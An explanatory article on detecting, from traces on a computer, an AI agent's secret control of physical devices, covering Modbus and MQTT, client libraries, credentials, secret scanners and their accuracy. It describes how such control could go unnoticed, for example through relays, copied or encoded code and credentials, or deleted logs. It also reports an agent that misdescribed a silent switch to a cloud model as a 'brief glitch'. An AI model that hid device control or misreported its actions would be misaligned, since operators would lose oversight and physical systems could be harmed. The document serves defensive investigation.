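# Host-side evidence that an AI agent is secretly controlling a device

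## How a program commands a device, and what that leaves on the computer

Host-side evidence of device control consists of the traces a program leaves on a computer when it sends commands to physical equipment: installed packages, passwords and keys, configuration files, scripts, and the operating system's logs. The programs considered here are AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code and operate other software over many steps. Some agents now run on computers that can also reach lamps, pumps, robots or factory controllers, and an agent that can run a script on such a computer may be able to move something in the physical world.

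Hidden device control means commands to a physical device that the agent's operator has not authorised and has not been told about. A host-side indicator is a trace on the computer itself, rather than in its network traffic, that suggests device control. Most of these traces are in the agent's workspace, which is the files, installed software, environment variables and running processes that the agent can read or change. The agent may therefore be able to alter the evidence about its own conduct.

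No published experiment has had an agent try to hide its control of a device from an investigator who examines the host. The available evidence comes from related research on industrial malware, leaked credentials, agent benchmarks and system logging, which applies to this case to varying degrees.

### The equipment at the far end

Operational technology refers to systems that monitor or drive physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic arrangement as a control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor. In factories and waterworks, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer whose memory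 holds user-written instructions for timing, counting and control.

Human operators usually change set points from a screen connected to the controller. A program on an ordinary computer can do the same by sending the controller a message in an agreed format, called a protocol. Many of these commands only change a number in the controller's memory. The controller's own logic then moves the machine on its next cycle, which according to NIST can come milliseconds or minutes later.

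### Modbus and MQTT

Modbus has been in industrial use since 1979. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) presents a device's memory as four tables: discrete inputs, coils, input registers and holding registers. Discrete inputs and coils hold single bits. Each register is a numbered memory cell that holds a 16-bit number, which is a whole number from 0 to 65,535. A program can read all four tables but can write only to coils and holding registers. According to *Modbus details*, in the documentation of the small Modbus library MinimalModbus, coils are typically used for digital outputs and holding registers for settings.

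The client, the program that starts the exchange, sends a function code for an action, usually followed by an address and, for a write, a value. Code 3 reads holding registers and code 6 writes one of them. The device checks that it supports the function code, that the address exists and that the value is acceptable. It then carries out the action and replies, or returns an error. None of these checks verifies the client's identity, so any program that can reach the device on port 502, the network port reserved for Modbus, can write to it unless a firewall or a setting on the device blocks it. This weakness is common in industry, and NIST lists many operational protocols as having no authentication at any level.

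An investigator may find no password or key for a pump on the computer that controls it over basic Modbus, because the pump doesn't require one. The commands can also be hard to understand, because Modbus-IDA leaves it entirely to the vendor to decide which machine function each register number controls. Register 40 might set motor speed on one controller and an alarm threshold on another, so an investigator needs the vendor's map to interpret a script that writes 1,500 to register 40.

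The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describe a newer variant, Modbus Security, which requires both sides to authenticate with certificates and wraps the old messages in TLS, the encryption that secures web traffic. It runs on port 802. *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes comparable protection for Modbus over serial cables.

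MQTT, which is widespread in home automation and connected sensors, relays messages through a server usually called the broker. Under the MQTT 5.0 standard from OASIS, an industry standards consortium, a client publishes a message to the broker under a topic name, such as "kitchen/lamp/set", and the broker forwards it to every client subscribed to a matching topic. The sending computer holds the broker's address and the topic name but doesn't need the lamp's network address, so an investigator who searches the computer for that address may find nothing.

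A client can log in to the broker with a username and password, or with a device certificate, a signed file that is used with a private key to prove the client's identity. The MQTT standard leaves the choice to whoever builds the system, and some brokers require neither. The standard also allows encrypted connections, private tunnels and proxies, and MQTT inside WebSocket, a channel that web pages use. Someone watching the network may therefore not recognise legitimate MQTT traffic.

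OPC UA and S7comm also come up often in industrial settings. OPC UA, which the OPC Foundation maintains, is a vendor-neutral standard that presents a machine's data and functions as named objects and includes role-based security. S7comm is Siemens' proprietary protocol for its S7 PLCs, and other manufacturers have their own equivalents.

### One command, step by step

Suppose an agent is to raise the speed of a PLC-controlled pump from 1,200 to 1,500 revolutions per minute. The agent writes a short script that either loads a client library, which is ready-made code for handling a protocol (pymodbus for Modbus, paho-mqtt for MQTT), or builds the message itself, byte by byte. The script then requests a network socket, the program's end of a network connection, from the operating system, or opens a serial port if a cable runs straight to the equipment. It sends the message, which may pass through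 a gateway that converts network traffic to a serial line. The PLC stores 1,500 in the register that holds the speed set point, sends a reply, and drives the motor faster on its next cycle.

| Step | What it can leave on the agent's computer |
|---|---|
| Writing the script | A file, a backup copy or a line of command history; very little if the agent passes the code straight to the interpreter |
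| Forming the message | An installed package and its records, or the agent's own code |
| Finding the target | An address, topic name or register map, in a configuration file, an environment variable or the script |
| Proving identity | A password, private key or device certificate; nothing for basic Modbus |
| Opening the connection | An open socket or serial port while the program runs; afterwards, an entry only if something was logging |
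| Passing a broker or gateway | Nothing further, though the broker may keep its own log |
| Changing the register and moving the motor | The controller's reply, if the script saved it; the plant's own data store may hold the change |

The items in the first four rows, such as a library, a register map and a working key, show that a computer could command a device, but they can all be present on one that has never sent a command. To show that a command was sent, an investigator needs evidence from the lower rows: a runtime record (a log of what a program did while it ran, such as the processes it started and the connections it opened), a saved reply, or a record kept on another machine.

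Even a log of the connection may not show whether a program changed anything on the device. With Modbus, a script that only reads temperatures uses the same library and port as one that changes the set point. The difference is in the function code inside the message, so a log that holds only the time, the program and the destination will look the same for both. Finding a Modbus library on a water engineer's computer, or even a regular connection from it to a PLC, is therefore weak evidence that anyone has altered the process.

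### Why investigators look at the host

A network monitor can read the function code, register and value directly from unencrypted Modbus traffic. Encryption hides these fields. The IETF's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a guide to the traces defenders use to recognise intrusions, notes that malicious traffic increasingly uses the same encryption as ordinary web traffic and blends in with it. If commands go through a relay, the monitor shows a connection to the relay but not the pump behind it.

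The computer that forms the command must hold its contents unencrypted before sending it. Before a program can encrypt "write 1,500 to register 40", it must have the register number and the value in memory, along with the code that puts them in order and any key the connection needs. This is the main argument for host evidence, but it only guarantees that the material exists at the moment of sending, not an hour later. The IETF guide describes malware that stores its settings in scrambled form, or only in memory, where recovery can require a memory dump from the running machine. It also notes that many small connected devices cannot run endpoint security software, and that some attacks switch such software off. The guide recommends using network and endpoint defences together.

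An exception arises when another machine forms the message. An agent can send a general instruction such as "lamp on" to a home hub, a cloud service or a tool server, which then builds the message the lamp understands. The agent's own computer needs only the instruction and a way to reach the intermediary, so a search of it for Modbus code or a lamp maker's library would correctly find neither.

### Agents that control devices openly

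*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed with this arrangement, which its builders use daily for home automation. Three agents, each using a different company's model, ran on a desktop computer, an Android phone and a mini-PC. The testbed also had five lights, three smart switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. The agents exchanged messages through an MQTT broker on the desktop computer. The mini-PC passed device commands to Home Assistant, a popular home-automation program, which sent them to the devices.

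The researchers timed 150 commands along this path. An agent's message took about 36 milliseconds to reach the broker. Home Assistant then took about 29 milliseconds to check the device's state, 28 to make the call and 24 to confirm the result. The whole sequence took roughly 117 milliseconds. An agent on the desktop computer or the phone sent only the first message, and another machine formed the device call.

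The agent on a phone that joined the testbed later used a more unusual method. It controlled devices whose makers offer no programming interface by operating the makers' own phone apps through the screen. Because the app forms the command, the phone would show no client library belonging to the agent. It would show the installed app, which millions of people have, and a permission that lets software press the app's buttons.

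A monitor at the home's internet connection would have missed all 280 operations in a ten-minute session (50 published messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands), because none of the MQTT traffic went to an outside address. On one occasion, though, network evidence revealed more than the agent's own account. Zhan and colleagues overloaded the original phone agent with data, and its software silently switched to a cloud model. The MQTT messages looked normal and the agent reported only a "brief glitch", while a capture of network traffic showed ten look-ups of the cloud provider's address.

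An agent's name in the message log also does not prove that the agent sent the command. In an audit of 100 commands, every one carried a sender, a time and an identifying number. But when the researchers sent messages with no sender, with a false sender and with replayed old content, and published directly to a safety-critical topic, the broker accepted all of them.

The study covers a single installation that its builders designed and ran, and nobody in it was trying to hide device control from an investigator. It does show that agents that control physical devices are already a normal part of some households. An MQTT library, a broker login and a script that switches lights are all expected on a computer running such an agent, so a scanner that looks for any kind of device control will raise an alarm every day and be useless. The operator has to decide which agent may command which device,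 and for what purpose, before any trace can count as evidence of unauthorised control.

A record of what the agents did can help with the comparison. A machine later added to the testbed logs tasks and device changes from a copy of the MQTT traffic. It issues no commands and holds no device credentials. A rogue program could still bypass it, because the broker lets a client publish directly to an agent's inbox without copying the message to the monitoring channel.

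### Undeclared control, innocent gaps and removed traces

In undeclared control, an agent controls a device without authorisation but does not try to hide what it is doing. For example, it might install paho-mqtt under its usual name, save its script in the project folder and start switching a fan that its operator never mentioned. Because the traces are in the expected places, a routine inventory of packages and scripts could reveal this control, provided someone compared the result with a list of permitted devices.

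Traces can be missing even though nobody set out to remove them. Many agents work in a temporary container, a sealed-off software environment that may disappear when the job ends. Old logs may expire under a retention policy, or nobody may have switched logging on. The home testbed had such a gap when the researchers disconnected the phone's WiFi. The phone's agent could not publish audit records for the 35.7 seconds the phone took to regain contact by another path. If the agent had acted just before the connection dropped, the record of the action would have arrived more than half a minute late.

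Removed traces are those that an agent or a person has deliberately deleted or altered. The IETF guide warns that historical records may be incomplete because of retention policies, or compromised by techniques such as the falsification of file dates. Logs that expired and logs that somebody erased can look alike on the disk, and NIST notes that without proper logs it may be impossible to determine what caused a security event. An investigator can tell the cases apart using a copy that the agent had no permission to change, such as logs forwarded to a separate server or the broker's own connection log. If that copy contains entries that the host lacks, and the host's retention settings do not account for the difference, deliberate removal becomes the more likely explanation.

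## Imported libraries and installed packages

A program that commands a pump through a client library needs that library's code on the computer. Agents' scripts are often written in Python, whose libraries are usually installed from PyPI, the public package index, with a tool such as pip. An investigator can look for a library such as pymodbus in four places, and a match means something different in each: the project's dependency list, the folder of installed packages, the import statements in source code, and the memory of a running process.

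### Where a library shows

A dependency list names the packages a project needs. In Python it is often a text file called requirements.txt, with one package per line, such as "pymodbus==3.15.0". A lockfile is more complete. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) explains that stricter package managers use a lockfile to record every package they install, including those that other packages need. A scanner reads these files as text, without running anything. A match shows only that the library is listed, because the project may never have been installed. A library can also be installed without being listed, because the command "pip install pymodbus" does not add a line to requirements.txt.

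Pip puts a package's code in a folder usually called site-packages, next to a record of the package's name, version and installer and a list of its files with checksums. Inventory tools and the command "pip list" read these records. A record that matches a library shows that the library is present. One computer can have many Python environments, each with its own site-packages folder, and "pip list" covers only the one it runs in. An investigator has to search the disk for the others.

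An import statement such as "from pymodbus.client import ModbusTcpClient" shows that a script refers to the library, but not that the script ever ran. A simple scanner searches for the text, while a better one parses the file and so ignores mentions in comments. Both need a table matching package names to import names, because the two can differ. For example, scripts import paho-mqtt as "paho.mqtt" and pyserial as "serial".

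The best evidence of use is in a running process. Python keeps a list of loaded modules in each process's memory. If pymodbus is on that list, the program has loaded the library, though it may not have contacted any device. Reading the list from outside the process requires a debugger, a memory dump or logging set up beforehand. The operating system's list of files a process has loaded is easier to get, but it mostly covers compiled libraries. Because pymodbus consists of plain Python files, which the interpreter reads and then closes, that list would normally show the interpreter but not pymodbus. Both lists disappear when the process ends.

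Some compiled programs contain the names of their libraries, even though they have no import statements. The build tool for the Go language normally writes each library's name and version into the finished program, where a scanner can find them without the source code. A C program that loads a shared library has the library's filename in its header. If the build copied the library's code into the program instead, the only clue may be leftover text, such as an error message.

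### Common libraries and what people use them for

| Equipment or protocol | Libraries | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| MQTT | paho-mqtt, aiomqtt | Home automation, sensor readings, alerts from monitoring programs |
| Modbus | pymodbus, MinimalModbus, libmodbus (C) | Reading electricity meters and solar inverters, plant monitoring |
| Siemens PLCs | python-snap7 | Collecting production data |
| OPC UA | python-opcua, asyncua | Sending machine data to databases and dashboards |
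| Robots | rclpy, part of the ROS 2 robot software | Teaching, research, simulation |
| Drones | pymavlink, MAVSDK | Reading flight logs, simulated flights |
| Serial ports | pyserial | Hobby boards, GPS receivers, laboratory instruments |

The same Modbus library can both read from a device and write to it. *ICSSPulse* (Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform for testing the security of industrial systems. Its Modbus module uses pymodbus for every task, including reading chosen registers, writing to them, searching for active devices and listing whole ranges of a device's memory. In one test, the researchers connected the platform to a simulated water tank with valves that opened on a scale of 0 to 10. They wrote 500 to the fill valve's register, and the valve moved to 5 because the simulator divided the value by 100. With python-opcua, they browsed a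 simulated production line, read its variables and changed a motor's speed. The platform uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, only to write the test reports.

The researchers also used pymodbus to build some of the targets, on a server that imitated a PLC, a sensor and an actuator. A record that pymodbus is installed therefore doesn't show whether a computer is reading a meter, opening a valve, searching a network for controllers or imitating a controller for practice.

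The source code can narrow this down. Pymodbus has separate modules for clients and servers, and separate functions for reading and writing registers, so a script that calls a write function deserves more attention than one that only reads. Even then, the target may be a simulator, as it was in all of the ICSSPulse tests. A program that uses the MQTT client in PyPI's *paho-mqtt* uses the same function to publish a temperature reading and the command "lamp on", so an investigator has to look at the topic and content of the message.

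### How common the libraries are

Paho-mqtt and pymodbus are both widely used. A January 2026 copy of code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government page of package statistics, listed 3,842,721 downloads of paho-mqtt in one month and 463 other packages that depend on it. For pymodbus, ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org : pymodbus*, a page in a public catalogue of software packages, listed 510,350 monthly downloads in April 2025. pepy.tech's *pymodbus* listed 1,466,224 over 30 days in October 2026, though the two services may count differently.

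These numbers greatly overstate how many people use the libraries. The public dataset has one entry for each download, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. A build server that reinstalls paho-mqtt every hour would add 24 downloads a day, and pepy.tech's figure includes automated builds of this kind. In *Paho Python 1.2 available* (2016), a Paho developer named Roger doubted that his library had reached two million downloads, because copying between servers and other automatic traffic seemed to account for most of the count. The figures still support the conclusion that a scanner that reports every copy of these libraries will mostly report ordinary software.

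### Matches with an innocent explanation

Many programs use device libraries only to collect data. PyPI Stats' *python-protocol-gateway* describes a program that reads data over Modbus and other protocols and translates it into MQTT. The program requires pymodbus, paho-mqtt, pyserial and python-can, a library for the CAN networks in vehicles and machines. A detector that flags each of these libraries would therefore raise four alerts for one installation, on a computer that may never change a setting on any device.

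Other libraries are installed because another package needs them. Installing aiomqtt, for example, also installs paho-mqtt, because aiomqtt is "wrapped around paho-mqtt", according to code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page for aiomqtt. A large program can require hundreds of libraries. Debian's *Packaging Dependencies for Home Assistant* counts 666 Python modules that Home Assistant requires and that Debian, a version of Linux, does not yet supply. Recent versions of pip add an empty marker file to packages that somebody requested directly but not to those installed as dependencies, which helps tell them apart. The marker doesn't identify who made the request, so it can't show whether the agent or its operator installed the package.

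Container images, the stored templates from which containers start, cause the most confusion because their builders may have installed a lot of software that the current user never asked for. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : pypi : paho-mqtt* lists 527 images that contain the library. An investigator would expect Home Assistant to be among them, but the list also includes Glances, a system monitor; Tautulli, which tracks viewing on home media servers; LocalStack, which imitates Amazon's cloud services for software testing; and a desktop of Kali Linux, which security testers use. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : pypi : pyserial* lists 710 images that contain pyserial, including one for Deluge, a file-sharing program.

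The Siemens library, python-snap7, is much rarer than paho-mqtt. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : pypi : python-snap7* lists only nine images, some of them for the server-monitoring program Checkmk. Finding the library on an office computer is therefore more surprising, though it can still have an ordinary explanation.

An investigator can rule out many of these alarms by comparing the container with its original image. Docker, the most common container software, can list the files that have changed since a container was created. An investigator can't infer anything about the agent from paho-mqtt if it was already in the image. But if pymodbus appeared while the agent was working on a spreadsheet, the operator has a reason to ask what it was for.

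### Libraries that a scan misses

A scan can miss a library even when nobody has tried to hide it. Programmers sometimes copy a library's source files into a project, perhaps to fix a bug or because the computer has no internet access. MinimalModbus is easy to copy because its code is a single file. The copy has no installation record and needs no line in a dependency list. A scanner can compare the file's checksum with those of published releases, but they won't match if the programmer has edited the file.

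Some programs choose their libraries while they run. Home Assistant, for example, reads the owner's settings and loads the matching device modules by name. A scanner that searches the main program for "import pymodbus" may find only a general instruction to load a module whose name is stored in a variable. The library's name is in the settings or in the plug-in that the program loads.

A search of Python packages also misses libraries written in other languages. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : apk : alpine/libmodbus* lists the C library libmodbus in the image for Netdata, a monitoring program. It is a system package there, so "pip list" would not show it. The solar-charging program evcc uses a Modbus library written in Go, according to ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : golang : github.com/evcc-io/modbus*, and the industrial malware FrostyGoop also used one. An agent working at the command line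 may not import anything, since it can publish an MQTT message with a one-line call to mosquitto_pub, a small ready-made program. An agent that writes its own protocol code also doesn't need a client library.

### How accurate inventory tools are

Several tools automate the search and produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a piece of software. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four of these tools on 200 Python projects chosen at random from popular GitHub repositories. They installed each project's dependencies in a clean environment, recorded what pip had installed, and compared that list with each tool's inventory. Precision is the share of listed packages that were in the clean installation, and recall is the share of installed packages that the tool listed.

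| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% |
| GitHub SBOM Tool | 33.7% | 57.3% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% |

Microsoft's tool did best, but in the average project it missed a third of the packages, and more than half of the packages it listed were not in the clean installation. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that the two tools that did relatively well in its tests, gh-sbom and cdxgen, had recall of 58.50% and 42.96% and agreed on only 32.83% of packages in Python projects.

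A Python program can import any installed library, even if no dependency file lists it. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 cases in which GitHub's inventories gave no version for a Python library. In 3,614 of them, the library was not listed in requirements.txt, although another dependency file may have listed it or another package may have required it.

GitHub's tool did much better on JavaScript, with 88.2% precision and 86.7% recall. That test was easier because every JavaScript project in the sample had a lockfile, and the researchers took the correct list of packages from it. Even so, Syft found only 40.0% of the packages and Trivy 26.5%.

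These percentages are averages over all packages, including many that other packages require, so they don't give the chance of missing pymodbus on an agent's computer. A library that requirements.txt names directly should be easier to find. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) reports that inventory tools detect components reliably when they have the package manager's files, but miss some when they don't. Both sets of accuracy figures also come from scans of source repositories, where a tool has to work out what an installation would contain. An investigator with access to the computer can read the installation records directly, which should miss fewer packages but won't reveal source files that somebody copied in by hand.

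In the tests in *Poking Around in the Dark*, most tools produced an SBOM with no components in uncertain cases, which an investigator could mistake for a clean result. Cdxgen instead creates a Python environment and installs the listed components, and another tool, ORT, can run a project's setup.py file. In an agent's workspace, installing packages would alter the evidence and running setup.py could execute code the agent wrote, so an investigator should use these functions only on a copy, on an isolated machine.

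## Broker logins, device keys and certificates

A login usually belongs to one broker and a device certificate to one device, so a credential in an agent's workspace can show which equipment the agent was able to reach. A copy of the MQTT library paho-mqtt doesn't show this, because copies are much the same wherever they are used. A login can also remain useful evidence if the agent replaces paho-mqtt with its own MQTT code, because the agent still has to log in to a broker that requires a password.

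### What a client must present

To log in to an MQTT broker with a username and password, a program sends both in its first message. The broker checks them against its own records and accepts or refuses the connection. Whoever runs the broker chooses the password, so it can be any text, such as "kitchen2024".

A device certificate contains a public key, usually a name for the device, and the signature of the certificate authority that issued it. To log in, the client sends the certificate and then signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The broker checks that it trusts the issuer and that the client's signature matches the public key. The private key never crosses the network, but the client must be able to use it, so the certificate alone is not enough to log in.

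Cloud services for devices often put everything a client needs to connect into one line, called a connection string. In Microsoft's Azure IoT Hub it has the form "HostName=...;DeviceId=...;SharedAccessKey=...". The program uses the shared key to sign a token that expires after a set time, and sends the token instead of the key. If an investigator finds only a token, it may have already expired.

In OPC UA, each client program normally has its own application certificate. The server keeps a list of trusted certificates, and an administrator usually has to add a new client's certificate before the server will accept it. The server may require a username and password as well. OPC UA also has a mode without security, in which a client can connect without a trusted certificate.

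### Where the credentials are

| Credential | Usual places | Recognisable format |
|---|---|---|
| Broker username and password | Script, settings file, environment variable, command line | None, apart from nearby names such as "mqtt_password" |
| Client certificate and private key | Files ending in .pem, .crt or .key; a key store | Text files have header lines such as "BEGIN CERTIFICATE" and "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY" |
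| Cloud device connection string | Settings file, environment variable, script | Labelled fields in one line |
| OPC UA application certificate | The client program's certificate folder | Standard structure, but often in binary files that a text search misses |

A key store is a protected area, in software or on a security chip, that lets programs use a key. Some key stores never release the key itself. An environment variable is a piece of text that a program receives when it starts. It disappears when the program ends, but a file such as .env can set it again the next time the program runs.

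Agents can also leave credentials in the configuration files for their tools. Many agents connect to outside tools through small programs called MCP servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. It also cites a survey of public GitHub files that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (9%) were valid. These files are often in JSON, a structured text format, and *Agent Audit* (2026) notes that the general code scanners Bandit and Semgrep treat JSON files as opaque data. Its own scanner reads nine MCP configuration formats.

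The agent's conversation history can also hold credentials, because the agent's software adds the output of each command to it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed the running programs. One program's command line contained a cloud key, which then stayed in the history for later turns. A scanner that looks for "api_key=" followed by a value could easily miss the key, because it was inside a longer shell expression.

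Some keys in a transcript may be fake. Xia and Park's program, SlotGuard, replaces each key it detects with an invented one in the same format before the text goes to the model's provider. When a local command needs the real key, SlotGuard puts it back. In a test with 852 planted credentials, the full program leaked none, while a simpler version that only swapped in invented keys leaked 23.5%. Anyone searching the provider's copy would find realistic keys that don't work. The real ones would be on the agent's computer, in a table that SlotGuard keeps for one session.

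### How a secret scanner works

Secret scanners search files for credentials, usually by first comparing the text with a list of templates called regular expressions. For example, a template can match some Amazon access keys because they start with "AKIA", and an Azure connection string because it has three labels in a fixed order. A template broad enough to match passwords like "kitchen2024" would also match a great deal of ordinary text.

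The next step is often a randomness test, because machines generate most long keys at random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. The string "aaaa" scores 0, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. The scanner reports strings above a threshold, such as 3.5, so it would not report "kitchen2024", which scores about 3.3. Ordinary text can also score above the threshold. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1, roughly the same as a random-looking string of 47 letters and digits.

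A context check then looks at the surrounding text. In paho-mqtt, the function that sets the login is called "username_pw_set", so a word inside its brackets is probably a username or password even if it looks harmless. Context can also mislead. Basak and colleagues found that one scanner reported "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the address of a GitLab help page, because its rule for GitLab tokens required the word "gitlab" near a string of the right length.

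Some scanners finish with live verification, trying the credential on the service it belongs to. A successful login shows that the credential works now, but a credential that fails may still have worked last week, before somebody changed the password. Verification can disconnect a device, because an MQTT broker allows only one connection per client identifier and the test login may reuse the device's identifier. The test also adds an entry to the broker's log that looks like real use.

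Private keys allow a safer check, because anyone who has the private key can calculate the public key and compare it with known certificates. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, searched public container images and found 52,107 private keys after filtering out test keys. They scanned the internet and found 740 of the keys (1.4%) in use on 275,269 hosts, some of which ran MQTT services. An internet scan misses private networks and keys that only clients use, so more of the keys may be in use. A private key in an agent's container may therefore have come with the image. Comparing the container with its original image, as with libraries, can rule this out.

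### How accurate the scanners are

Basak and colleagues tested nine scanners on a benchmark of 818 public GitHub repositories. The benchmark contains 97,479 candidate strings labelled by hand, of which 15,084 are real secrets. Recall in the table is the share of distinct secrets that a tool found at least once in the right repository.

| Tool | Precision | Recall, all secrets | Recall, private keys | Recall, passwords |
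|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 75% | 36% | 33% | 23% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 99% | 85% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% | 53% | 15% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 59% | 17% |

Gitleaks found the most secrets, but more than half of its alerts were wrong. GitHub's scanner was right more often but missed most of the secrets. With every copy of a secret counted and the exact file and line required, GitHub's scanner had a recall of only 3%, while Gitleaks reached 86%. The tools missed some secrets for simple reasons, such as skipping HTML files or having no rule for a particular service's keys.

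All four tools did better on private keys than on passwords, which suggests that a scan is more likely to find a device's private key than a broker password. The evidence on passwords is limited, though, because the benchmark had only 60 distinct ones. The candidate strings were also collected using 761 text patterns, so the benchmark may have missed passwords that fit none of them.

Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, used GPT-2, an early language model, to turn each string into a list of numbers, and trained a second network to classify those lists. On a benchmark with 4,583 real credentials, their detector had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.973, compared with 0.858 for CredSweeper, the best earlier tool. The two scores may not measure the same task. CredSweeper's came from the benchmark's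 own published results, in which tools search whole files. Biringa and Kul's network sorts strings into eight types of credential, and they describe no category for ordinary text.

Pattern searches for secrets raise false alarms on code from a language model, because the model writes placeholders for the user to fill in later. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code. Its patterns matched 1,380 conversations, but many of the matches were placeholders. A classifier reduced the number to 209, and manual checks confirmed real secrets in 111, or 8% of the original matches. The user had supplied the secret in 84 of the 111, and these 84 contained only 34 different keys.

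The classifier was right 99.7% of the time on artificial test strings, but only 53% of the real conversations it flagged as containing a secret did contain one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not report how many of the conversations it rejected contained real secrets. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may write fewer placeholders or different ones. An agent's workspace is still likely to contain example passwords that never gave access to anything, so a match such as "mqtt_password = changeme" needs a manual check.

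More recent results on deployed software are also mixed. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on code that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors' browsers, using a list of 194 credentials compiled by a language model and a human analyst. The best scanner that only read files found 36.6% of the credentials. The best one that took account of the running program found 77.8%, and every scanner missed 27 (13.9%). File-only scanners found none of the credentials in encrypted settings, even though the decryption key was in the same code. Gorijala declares a conflict of interest as the developer of one of the tools, and the results come from a single organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud.

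### Credentials in agent skills

An agent skill is a package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts for the agent to run. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an online marketplace. They searched the instructions and scripts for words and formats linked to credentials, then examined the context of each match. This left 3,156 skills to test.

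The researchers ran each of these skills with the coding agent Claude Code in an isolated container. They supplied fake credentials through environment variables, configuration files and program arguments. Each credential carried a marker unique to the skill so they could trace a leak. Each skill ran three times on its normal task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in material it read. The container recorded network traffic, system calls, file changes and printed output.

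Two rounds of filtering left 1,427 skills that did something suspicious in these runs. Three reviewers examined all of them and judged most of them, 907, harmless because the skill openly stated that it sent the credential and needed to do so. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. The reviewers classed 437 of these as careless and 83 as malicious.

The 437 careless skills had 1,371 separate issues:

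| Where the credential appeared | Issues |
|---|---|
| Printed output, debug messages and service replies | 1,007 (73.5%) |
| Source code, documentation or configuration files | 249 (18.2%) |
| Command lines, process arguments or web addresses | 110 (8.0%) |
| Leftover files such as shell history and caches | 5 (0.4%) |

Older scanners miss many of these leaks because the source files contain no secret to match. Suppose a skill's instructions tell the agent to pass the user's broker password to a script, connect.py, which prints its settings for debugging. The instructions mention the password in ordinary English, and the script refers to it by a variable name. When the script runs, it prints the actual password, and the agent's software copies the output into the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that 76.3% of the affected skills required analyzing the instructions and code together,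 while 20.6% had the problem in the code alone and 3.1% in the instructions alone.

An investigator who searches only the project folder would miss credentials of this kind. Saved transcripts and captured output can also contain them, if the agent's software keeps those files on the computer, and so can old copies of files. After the developers of 107 skills removed credentials from their repositories, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

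The study looked for TLS keys and client certificates but had no separate category for broker logins or device connection strings. It also measured accidental leaks and theft, so its percentages don't show how often an agent secretly controlling a device would leave a credential behind.

### Whether credentials outlast disguised code

Credentials seem to be durable evidence because the broker or device determines what a client must present. A broker that requires a client certificate rejects any program without one, whatever language or library the program uses. An agent that renames everything in its script, or builds each MQTT message byte by byte, still needs the private key, or a way to use it, to connect.

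This reasoning holds only for equipment that checks credentials, which basic Modbus and some MQTT brokers don't do. Weak passwords are a partial exception, since an agent may guess one instead of having it in advance. An intrusion at a Mexican water utility involved generated password lists.

Even where the equipment does check, the agent needs access to the key only while it connects. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends keeping credentials in a secret manager, decrypting them only when they are used and clearing them from memory immediately afterwards. An agent that followed this advice for ordinary security reasons might leave no key on the disk. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keys tied to hardware, for which a search of the files may show at most a reference to the hardware.

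Changing the code doesn't remove the need for a credential, but a simple pattern search may miss one that is encoded or encrypted on the disk. Chen and colleagues show a skill with a client secret in Base64, which anyone can decode but which changes how the text looks. In Gorijala's tests, encryption defeated every file-only scanner.

A relay, such as a home hub or a tool server, can hold the credential in place of the agent, and the agent may hold only a login for the relay. A Home Assistant access token, for example, can give access to a whole house of devices without naming any of them. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) looked for hard-coded credentials in 10,655 MCP servers and reports that the servers frequently embed sensitive data. Such credentials may be in another program's files on the agent's computer or on a different machine.

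The hardest cases involve a credential that the agent is supposed to have. An operator might give an agent a broker login to read temperatures, and the same login might also let it switch a heater. *Agent Authenticator* lists excessive permissions like this among the common failures of agent systems, along with services being unable to tell an agent's actions from its human user's. The login would still be there however well the code was disguised, but finding it would tell the operator nothing new. A private key for a device that nobody assigned to the agent is much stronger evidence, but the operator would need records from outside the workspace to show that nobody assigned the device.

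### Certificate lists and connection logs

A certificate authority normally records the serial number, name and dates of each certificate it issues, and whether the certificate was later cancelled. Companies often run their own authority for their devices, and cloud services keep a similar register of devices. An investigator can look up a certificate found in the workspace to see which device it was meant for, when it was issued and, if recorded, who requested it.

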